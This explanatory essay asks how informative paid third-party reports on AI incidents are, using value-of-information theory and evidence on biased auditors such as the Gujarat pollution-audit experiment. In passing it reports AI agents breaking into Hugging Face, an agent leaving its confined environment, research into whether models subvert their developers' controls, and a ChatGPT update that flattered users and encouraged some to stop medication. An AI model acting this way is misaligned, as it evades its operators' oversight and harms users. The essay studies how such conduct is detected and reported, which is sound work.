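# How informative are paid third-party reports on AI incidents?

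## Who is paid to report on AI incidents?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system in use causes harm, nearly causes it, or acts outside what its operators authorised. Developers discover some incidents themselves and publish part of what they discover. Journalists, users and volunteers report others, as do paid observers. Paid observers are people or organisations outside the developer's line of command who receive money, or something worth money such as access or computing credits, for investigating and reporting what they find. Examples include a laboratory that tests a chatbot under contract and a hacker who collects a bounty for a flaw. The group also includes, as a special case, employees who can earn a reward for reporting their own company, even though they are inside the line of command they report on.

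AI incidents might go unexamined unless someone is paid to examine them, and the people paid often want another contract. How informative their reports are depends partly on what they were able to see and who paid them.

### Incidents, reports and streams

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition covers events that caused real-world harm (harm events) and events that could have done so but did not (near misses). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a narrower definition. Under its framework, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), an event is an incident only if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm to people's health,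 critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", so near misses are not counted as incidents. Readers therefore need to know which definition a tally of incidents uses in order to interpret it.

Wei and Heim's definition suits the study of paid observers better because it includes near misses, which are much of what an observer inside a company can hope to catch. Unauthorised action should be listed separately alongside it. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, may leave the computer environment its operators confined it to without damaging anything. This clearly breaches its instructions, even though it may be impossible to say whether it came close to causing harm.

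Wei and Heim also distinguish incidents from issues, or flaws, which are conditions of a system that can lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. A filter that fails when a user phrases a request in a certain way has a flaw. If somebody uses that phrasing to get help with a crime, that is an incident. Many paid observers look for flaws, and readers easily mistake their findings for reports of incidents.

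A report is an observer's account of an incident, or a statement that the observer looked for one and found none, given to someone else. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible report items from four existing schemes and kept 29, seven of them mandatory. The items include the date and description of the event, the severity of the harm and the type of model. A stream is the continuing flow of reports from one kind of source, such as one bounty programme or one contracted evaluator.

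Reports mainly go to developers, regulators and public databases. Developers can fix the fault, but they can also keep quiet about it. According to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025. China requires providers to open a channel for users' complaints and to report illegal content to the government. The EU's AI Act will require providers to report "serious incidents" to national regulators once the duty applies. California's law covers certain safety and security incidents at frontier developers and adds a hotline for the public. Public databases take submissions from anyone and publish what their editors accept.

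Who receives a report affects what people are willing to disclose. The US aviation regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which cannot punish airlines and can promise pilots anonymity. Wei and Heim regard that system as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They add that one system rarely works well for both learning and punishment, because the prospect of a fine deters the people who know most from reporting.

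### Kinds of paid observer

Contracted evaluators are the most familiar kind. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes their routine: by agreement with the developer, an outside organisation gives a model questions or staged scenarios and analyses the responses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model this way before its public release. It had four business days, though a voluntary industry standard states that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Evaluators mostly find capabilities or flaws that a model shows in settings they built. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make such results informative outside the settings tested. Contracted evaluations therefore give decent evidence of what incidents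 could happen, but they reveal little about which have happened.

Embedded assessors work inside an AI company for a time, with access to its internal systems, so they may be able to read records of what models did during training and in the company's own use. By October 2026, six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, had office space at Anthropic and access roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic says the role includes reporting incidents and checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, has a similar but more restricted arrangement with OpenAI. One question in Apollo's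 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether models subvert their developers' controls during internal deployment, and a finding that they do would be an incident report in the full sense.

Bounty hunters earn money for each flaw that the company confirms. Anthropic runs bounty programmes through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with independent security researchers. According to Anthropic's *voluntary commitments*, the programmes cover holes in its computer security and weaknesses in its classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. A hunter who breaks a filter has demonstrated a flaw but usually cannot see whether anyone else has already exploited it, though the developer may be able to.

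Insiders see the most, and a reward can offset some of what they risk by speaking. The best-known example is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than a million dollars. An employee of an AI company could qualify only if the conduct also broke securities law, for instance by misleading investors about a known danger, so many incidents are excluded. The risks to insiders are real. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that they broke its rules on sensitive information.

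Some people are paid to watch a system while it runs. Test drivers of automated cars are the earliest example. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a paid safety driver behind the wheel. Federal investigators concluded that the driver had been looking at her phone. (Drivers whom the developer employs directly, as Uber did, are closer to insiders than to outside observers.) A newer version of the job is reading transcripts, which record what an AI agent did and the reasoning it wrote out. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit went through the records. There was so much material that they gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (quoted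 in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Both cases suggest that paid watchers can miss problems, so the lack of a report from them doesn't prove that nothing went wrong.

Companies that run commercial feeds sell reports to subscribers. The model again comes from computer security, where Recorded Future, an American company, sells its customers continuous reports on threats, using information from across the internet. Insurers are likely buyers of reports on AI incidents, since Wei and Heim list pricing insurance policies among the uses of incident data. The seller of a feed has no obligation to the company it reports on, but it does have a reason to keep the feed looking active.

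### Unpaid streams

Most public counts of AI incidents rest on sources that nobody pays to report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts reporting schemes into mandatory ones, voluntary ones and "citizen reporting" by the public, journalists and watchdog groups. The main unpaid streams are these:

- **News-based monitors.** The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor picks out incidents and hazards automatically from the reports of established media outlets.
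- **Volunteer databases.** The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database take submissions from the public, and editors filter them. Most of the top contributors to the first come from civil society.
- **Users.** People complain to the developer, or about it on social media.
- **Developers' own compulsory reports.** The law obliges the company to send them, and no outsider does the looking.

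These streams also have gaps. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that the databases mostly hold news events about AI systems of any kind. One entry from 2025, for example, concerned the New Orleans police's use of banned facial recognition software. Such an entry reveals little about how often a particular system fails. Wei and Heim add that the databases lack industry backing and often lack the details an engineer would need to learn from a case.

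Users can report problems quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and people soon complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some of them to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the change about a week later. It noticed the problem because enough people had posted about it, without any formal reporting system. Dai and colleagues, who give this example, caution that social media bring up the kind of failure that spreads well there. When an agent misbehaves inside a company's own servers, there is no affected user to post about it, and a paid observer may be the only outside witness.

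### Forms of payment and who pays

Observers can be paid in several ways and by several kinds of payer. In the table below, entries that name an organisation are actual arrangements. The rest are generic examples, several of them from insurance or policing.

| Form of payment | Observed company pays | Philanthropic funder pays | Insurer pays | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee or contract | Anthropic's funding of Accenture's assessment work | Grant for a single investigation | Surveyor's fee for inspecting a ship; subscription to an incident feed | Contract with a private testing laboratory |
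| Salary | Uber's test driver | Staff of a donor-funded evaluator such as METR | Risk engineers on the insurer's staff | Staff of the UK AI Security Institute |
| Pay per finding | Anthropic's bounties through HackerOne | Prize for each confirmed flaw | Reward for a tip about fraud | Reward for a tip about a crime |
| Share of a fine | — | — | — | Securities and Exchange Commission award |
| Payment in kind | Access and computing for METR and Transluce | Donated computing credits | Access to claims records | Time on a public supercomputer |

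The row for fines has a single entry because only the state can levy fines. The offending company pays the fine but has no say over who gets the money.

Observers often fall into two categories at once, taking no fee from AI companies but accepting other support from them. METR accepts no fee for its evaluations, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges access and tokens (the units in which companies meter model use) from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The research nonprofit Transluce likewise takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Computing and access are substantial benefits for a small nonprofit that studies the largest models.

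A company that controls access to an AI model can withhold what outside observers need, no matter who pays them. The British state pays the staff of the UK AI Security Institute, but *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

### The turn to outside assessors in 2026

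This was a specialist concern until the summer of 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in and the admissions that followed it drew wider attention. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into his company, and Sam Altman soon promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator six days later. At the end of the month six large companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. METR's place at Anthropic followed in October, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*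 named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

The promises came before any rules on funding or publication. Anthropic funds Accenture directly and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of that announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that condition, because it also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers judged OpenAI's November terms far short of what Altman had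 promised, and OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet. When NPR surveyed the field in September, no law required outside evaluation or set its scope, so each company was choosing its own observers and negotiating with each one separately.

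## What makes a report informative?

A report is informative to the extent that it, or its absence, should change what a reader believes about what happened. This depends less on the report's wording than on what the observer would have written if the facts had been different. Because each company negotiates separately with its observers, two reports with the same wording can come from very different arrangements and deserve very different weight.

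Suppose a company has deployed an AI agent, and there is a 10% chance that the deployment has a serious fault. The fault can stand for an incident, a flaw or anything else the reader wants to know about. Leaving a faulty deployment running costs $5 million. Pausing the deployment costs $1 million and avoids that loss. An outside observer inspects the deployment, then either reports a fault or stays silent.

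### How a report changes a probability

Such an observer has a detection rate, which is the share of real faults it reports, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of clean cases it reports as faults. Observer A has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 deployments like this one, about 100 have the fault, and A reports 80 of them. The other 900 are clean, and A reports 90 of those by mistake. So 80 of A's 170 reports are right, and a reader who receives one should raise the probability of a fault from 10% to 47%. A stays silent about the remaining 830 deployments, 20 of which have the fault, so silence should lower the probability from 10% to 2.4%.

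This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It has a shorter form in odds:

odds after a report = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A report from A has a ratio of 8, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 8 to 9, or 47% as before. Silence from A also has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of faults that A misses (20%) divided by the share of clean cases that A doesn't flag (90%), or 0.22.

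Although A is a fairly good observer, more than half of A's reports are wrong, because clean deployments outnumber faulty ones nine to one. Precision, the share of reports that are right, depends on how common faults are as well as on the observer. If half of all deployments were faulty and A's two rates stayed the same, A's precision would be 89%. The likelihood ratio would still be 8, so it describes A better than precision does.

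### Truth, severity, detail, credibility and influence

A report can be true but uninformative. Suppose an assessor writes every month that the agent "made some errors and completed other tasks correctly". The statement is accurate, but the assessor could write it about any agent in use, whether or not it had a serious fault, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, calls such a source "null-information" because its output has the same probabilities whatever the facts are.

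False reports can be informative. An observer who always reports the opposite of the truth is as useful as one who is always right, if the reader knows about the reversal. In Marschak's mathematics, the two observers are the same source with the labels swapped.

Severity is how much harm the event would do. It affects how the reader should act at a given probability, but it doesn't by itself make the event more probable. If an observer warns of catastrophe every week, another warning should hardly change the reader's estimate of the probability. A dry note about a minor fault, however, may be enough to convince the reader that the fault occurred.

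Marschak points out that extra detail can't hurt if it costs nothing, because the reader can ignore it. But it makes a report more informative only if the details would have been different had there been no fault. Eighty pages on how the assessor set up the tests may change the likelihood ratio no more than a single line would, whereas one log entry that only a real break-in could have produced may raise it enormously. Detail can also make up for delay. In Marschak's example, a detailed survey from two years ago may be worth more than a cruder one taken today.

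Credibility is how much readers trust the observer. This amounts to their own estimate of the two rates, and that estimate may be wrong. Influence is what people do because of the report, and it can have little to do with how informative the report is. A vivid report can start an inquiry even if it contains no information, and a regulator may never read an informative one.

### Measuring information in bits

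The likelihood ratio describes one report at a time. A buyer who is choosing between observers needs a figure for the whole stream, silences included. The usual one is mutual information, which measures how much the observer reduces the reader's uncertainty on average. Uncertainty here means entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when the probability is 50%, as with a coin toss, and 0 when the reader is certain. At 10%, the probability before the reader hears from A, it is 0.469 bits. A report from A raises the probability to 47% and entropy to 0.998 bits, so the reader is less certain than before. A's silence lowers entropy to 0.164 bits. A reports 17% of the time and is silent the other 83%, so the average remaining entropy is 0.306 bits. A therefore supplies 0.163 bits of information on average, and on this measure the reduction in uncertainty comes from its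 silences.

Two other observers look at the same deployment. Observer B is eager to report and flags 95% of faults, but also 60% of clean cases. Observer C is reluctant to report and flags 20% of faults and 1% of clean cases. The last column of the table shows each observer's value to the company, in millions of dollars.

| Observer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Probability after a report | Probability after silence | Information (bits) | Value |
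|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% | 0.163 | 0.23 |
| B (eager) | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% | 0.044 | 0 |
| C (reluctant) | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8.2% | 0.044 | 0.071 |

B and C supply the same amount of information to three decimal places, yet B is worth nothing and C is worth $71,000.

Measuring information in bits suits some purposes well. Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure of this type for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. A historian of AI incidents might reasonably use it. But the measure ignores consequences. Ronald Howard, an engineer, complained in 1966 that if losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for dinner are equally probable, news of either carries the same information (Marschak quotes the passage with approval). *The fitness value of information*,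 a paper about living organisms, likewise objects that entropy and mutual information don't separate relevant information from irrelevant information.

### The value of information

Howard proposed measuring information by how much it improves the outcome of a decision on average. In his example, a construction company is bidding for a contract and must decide how much to pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid. The answer is the company's expected profit with the spy's information minus its expected profit without it.

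The same subtraction gives the value of an observer for the deployment. With no observer, the company leaves the agent running, because that has an expected loss of 0.5 (a 10% chance of losing 5), while pausing loses 1. It would pause only if the probability of a fault rose above 20%, where the two losses are equal. With perfect information, it would pause only the faulty deployments, for an expected loss of 0.1, so no observer can be worth more than 0.4.

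A's reports lift the probability to 47%, well past 20%, so the company pauses when A reports and carries on when A is silent. A pause that catches a real fault saves 4 (the loss of 5 less the cost of pausing), and a pause on a false alarm wastes 1. With faults in 10% of cases, the value of acting on an observer's reports is

0.1 × 4 × detection rate − 0.9 × 1 × false alarm rate

For A this comes to 0.32 − 0.09 = 0.23, so the company should pay A at most $230,000. For C it is 0.08 − 0.009 = 0.071. For B it is 0.38 − 0.54 = −0.16, so the company would do better to ignore B than to pause whenever B reports. The value of B's reports is therefore zero, because they raise the probability to only 15% and the company would make the same decision whether or not B reported.

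B catches more faults than A but is still worthless here. An extra percentage point of false alarms harms the company more than twice as much as an extra point of detection helps it, and B's detection rate is only 15 points higher than A's while its false alarm rate is 50 points higher. Ranking observers only by the number of faults they caught would put B first.

Marschak calls a source "useless" if it is worth no more than null-information. A source can be useless for one decision and still be informative, as B is, because B's reports shift the odds.

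*CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, uses the name "value of information" for mutual information, which is the expected fall in entropy about one question from learning the answer to another. B and C would be equally valuable by that definition. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) shows that the two quantities agree in one setting, where the "action" is to state a probability and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A forecaster scored this way should pay for a report according to how many bits of information it provides. But a company deciding whether to pause an agent has only two options, and small shifts in belief often don't change its choice.

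*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that the value of a small amount of information also depends on its form. Even a very small amount has some value in the form that best suits the decision, but it is almost always worth nothing in the worst form. For this company, C's rare and fairly reliable alarms are a much better form than B's frequent and weak ones.

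### When one observer is better for everyone

A ranking of sources by value holds for only one decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied a stricter ranking, which he credits to three other mathematicians. Under this ranking, one source is more informative than another if, for every possible decision, a decision-maker can use it to achieve any expected losses achievable with the other.

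One source is at least as useful as another for every decision exactly when the weaker source is a garbled version of the stronger. Garbling means adding random noise to the stronger source's output without looking at the facts again. This condition lets us compare two sources without checking the endless decisions people might face. Blackwell proved the equivalence for questions with two possible answers, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the wider result and removed a remaining restriction. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains in modern terms that the stronger source is at least as good for every rational decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and losses.

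For instance, a copyist sees all of A's verdicts and repeats every fault A reports, but when A reports none, the copyist tosses a coin and reports a fault on heads. The copyist flags 90% of faults, which is more than A does, and 55% of clean cases. Nobody should prefer the copyist's reports to A's, because anyone who has A's verdicts can toss their own coin. Similarly, a company that releases an edited account of an assessor's findings, adding nothing it knows itself, gives the public a garbled version of those findings.

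Most pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. For observers who either report or stay silent, Marschak gives a test that uses two numbers. The first is how many times more likely a report is when there is a fault than when there isn't. The second is how many times more likely silence is when there isn't a fault than when there is. One observer outranks another only if it does at least as well on both. A scores 8 and 4.5, B scores 1.6 and 8, and C scores 20 and 1.2, so none of the three outranks another.

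So B must be the best choice for some decision. Suppose that a running fault costs $50 million. The company should then pause the agent unless the probability of a fault is below 2%. If A reports nothing, the probability is still 2.4%, so the company pauses whatever A reports, and A is worth nothing. If B reports nothing, the probability falls to 1.4%, so the company keeps the agent running, and B is worth 0.115. A still supplies nearly four times as many bits as B. Marschak proved in general that a report can supply more bits and be less valuable. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that a ranking by bits is guaranteed to hold for every decision only if every other reasonable measure of uncertainty gives the same ranking.

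Clear rankings do occur when an observer can choose where to look. Blackwell considered how to test whether two traits, each with a known frequency in a population, occur together by chance or at some other specified rate. The statistician can sample from people with or without either trait, and sampling from the rarest of these four groups is more informative than any other plan. If an assessor wants to know whether rule-breaking goes with a rarely used tool, they would therefore learn most by reading the sessions in which the agent used that tool, as long as these are the rarest group. However, the assessor must already know how common rule-breaking is, which will often be hard to establish.

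### Silence and the rule for reporting

An observer's silence is evidence against a fault only to the extent that the observer would have reported one. After A's silence, a fault is about a quarter as probable as before. After C's silence, the probability falls only from 10% to 8.2%, because C would not have reported most faults. An observer who isn't looking, such as a safety driver on her phone, gives no warning whether or not there is a problem, so her silence leaves the probability unchanged.

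Marschak gives the example of a guest who promises to send word only if they are coming, and a messenger who loses half the messages. If word arrives, the host can be sure the guest is coming, but if none arrives, the guest may be staying at home or the messenger may have lost the note. A messenger who confuses yes and no about one time in six, in either direction, has roughly the same capacity in bits, but leaves the host unsure whichever answer arrives.

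A, B and C could be equally skilled, read the same transcripts and form the same suspicions, but follow different rules for when to report. A would report on reasonable suspicion, B would report anything odd, and C would report only when nearly sure. Payment can change which rule someone follows. A bounty for each finding gives them a reason to report more, like B, while the hope of another contract gives them a reason to report less, like C.

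A reader who misses such a change can end up worse off than with no observer. If the company believes it has hired A but has really hired B, it pauses at every report and loses an average of $160,000 more than if it ignored them. Mistaking C for A can be worse. If a running fault costs $20 million, the company would pause the agent by default if it had no observer. But when it mistakes C's silence for A's, it keeps the agent running and loses an average of $629,000 more than if it had paused.

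An observer could reduce the problem by publishing a grade of suspicion instead of a yes or no. With four grades, divided where C, A and B would each start to report, readers could choose their own cut-off. The graded report is more informative in Blackwell's sense than any of the three observers' yes-or-no reports, because each of those can be reproduced by merging grades. It carries only slightly more information than A's report (0.171 bits against 0.163), but it is worth as much as the best of the three however large the loss from a fault. This assumes that payment doesn't distort the grades too.

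### If the probabilities and costs are guesses

The 10% chance of a fault and its $5 million cost are guesses, so a value computed from them is also a guess. Using the likelihood ratio partly avoids this problem because it depends on neither number. Two readers who disagree about how common faults are can both multiply their own odds of a fault by 8.

The value of an observer depends on both numbers, so it makes sense to vary them. The next table keeps the chance of a fault at 10% and varies the cost of a running fault, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

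| Cost of a running fault | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.265 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.115 | 0 |

The reluctant observer is best when faults do little harm, because only a strong alarm justifies a pause. When faults are very harmful, the company pauses by default and needs a strong reason to carry on, so the eager observer is best. A is best over a wide range in between. The first row also matters when the company bears only part of the harm. If users would suffer 3 of the 5 and the company 2, A's reports have no value to the company, although acting on them would reduce the overall loss by 0.23.

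Varying the chance of a fault, with its cost back at 5, gives similar results. A has some value whenever that chance is between 3% and 53%, and is the most valuable of the three from about 4% to 45%. A buyer who can't say whether the chance is 5% or 20% can therefore still choose A with some confidence. The conclusion that B is worthless is much less robust, because it fails once the chance of a fault exceeds 14% or a fault costs more than 6.7.

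*Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) offers a theory for decision-makers who won't commit to a single prior probability. It ranks one source above another if some matrix converts the first source's table of rates into the second's. It drops the requirement that the matrix represent random noise, so more pairs of sources can be compared. But it doesn't help in choosing between A, B and C, because each table converts into the others and all three tie.

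The observer's own detection and false alarm rates are probably the guesses that deserve the most suspicion, because a reader can estimate them properly only from cases where the answer is known. A loses its value if its false alarm rate is 36% instead of 10%, even though it still catches four faults in five.

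## What happens when the observed company pays the observer?

A company that pays for its own inspection usually picks the inspector, can pick someone else next time, and gains from a clean report. An inspector who wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to leave doubtful cases out of the report.

### How the next contract changes this report

Consider an assessor whose yearly contract with an AI company is worth $100,000 after costs. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The company renews with a probability of 80% after a clean report and 50% after a report of a fault, so reporting a fault costs the assessor $30,000 on average. Silence is risky too. Perhaps one missed fault in ten comes to light, and the assessor then loses $400,000 of work elsewhere. An assessor who cares only about money will report a fault if

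probability of a fault × chance that a miss comes to light × cost of an exposed miss > drop in the chance of renewal × value of the contract

With these figures, the assessor reports only when at least 75% sure. If misses came to light twice as often, the cut-off would fall to 37.5%. If they came to light half as often, the assessor would never report anything, however sure. The formula leaves out a good deal, including assessors' consciences and the embarrassment of false alarms. But it shows how doubtful cases can go unreported even if nobody offers a bribe or mentions the next contract.

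An assessor who wants to please a client can do so in several ways. Falsehood, such as recording a measurement that nobody took, is the easiest to prove, because a second inspector can take the measurement. Softening is harder to prove. An assessor might describe an agent's escape from its test environment as "unexpected tool use" and put it in an appendix, and each sentence would be defensible. The assessor might also ask only questions that the system will probably pass. Every answer in the report is then true, but a faulty system would have passed too, so the report's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

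Client selection can bias reports even if no assessor slants a report. Suppose half the assessors on the market are like observer A in the earlier example, who reports a fault in 17% of deployments, and half are like the reluctant observer C, who does so in about 3%. After each round, companies drop any assessor who reported a fault, and the assessors never change their standards. Assessors like A make up 31% of those still working after five rounds and 17% after ten. The companies then hear about far fewer of their real faults.

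### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

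Many auditors charged too little to have taken all the measurements they reported. Control plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), whereas a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. In interviews, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and made four changes for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

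- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to backcheck 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew about the backchecks but not when they would happen.
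- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise backchecks at control plants, so the researchers could compare reported and independently measured pollution in both groups. These control plants weren't a purely random sample, because those whose auditors also worked in the treatment group got priority. The table combines the researchers' estimates across eight air and water pollutants.

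| | Plant chooses and pays | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Excess of audit readings just under the limit | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

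"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The pattern was clearest for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. Auditors put 73% of control plants in that range, but backchecks found only 19% there and 59% above the limit. Random variation between the two visits could explain individual mismatches, but not why so many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues conclude that, for this pollutant at least, auditors were making numbers up.

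These figures also give a rough idea of the auditors' detection rates. If auditors never reported a violation where the backcheck found none, they reported about 35% of violations under the old system and about 86% under the reformed one. If they sometimes raised false alarms, both rates were lower. Assuming no false alarms, a clean reading reduced the probability of a violation from 44% to 34% under the old system and from 39% to 8% under the reformed one. The regulator could have learned only a little from a clean reading under the old system, and in practice its reviews of audit reports were mostly a formality.

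The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the treatment group. The estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the regulator punished offenders, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from accurate reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

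### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers can't tell how much each change contributed because they made them all together. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. A central pool does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without doing better work. In the formula above, random assignment stops the plant from punishing a bad report by hiring someone else, while backchecks raise the chance that a miss is discovered.

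The study offers limited evidence on the separate effects of the parts. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. Both groups entered the second year at the same time, though, so this comparison relies on assumptions about how reports would otherwise have changed. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck also reported more accurately at control plants, perhaps because they realised that any plant could be backchecked.

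The results count much more clearly against another explanation, that better auditors joined the reformed system. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once (15 out of 34 in the second year). When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treatment plants than at control plants. The same firms, with the same training and equipment, reported differently depending on who hired them and whether anyone was checking.

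About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty control plants were among them. Backchecks can't help when a company never commissions a report. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the inspected companies pay into it. The experiment lasted only two years, which may be too short for auditors and backcheckers to start colluding.

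### Other company-paid reports

Observational studies have found the same pattern. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply other companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory itself paid for the audit. The payer was not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may come from better-run factories being more willing to pay. Auditors also reported fewer violations if they had audited the factory before. This is a concern for embedded assessors, who need to stay at a company for a long time to understand its systems.

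Duflo and colleagues describe a study in which Strobl and Xia compared two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more future business at stake.

Facebook's privacy assessments show how little a company-paid report can reveal, even if nobody falsifies anything. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to do it. The order required each assessment to certify that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance of protection. A negative report would have left Facebook without the certification it needed, so the assessor had little room to write one.

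The assessor found the controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The Commission later fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the order. A reader might have guessed in advance that the assessor would write much the same thing if the controls were failing.

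### How far this carries over to AI

None of the AI sources cited here reports a comparable experiment that randomly varied who chose and paid the evaluator. The case for applying Gujarat's results to AI therefore rests on how similar the arrangements are. AI companies pick their evaluators, which is why experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* worry about independence. The companies can also decline to invite an evaluator back, and they benefit from clean reports when they sell products or shares.

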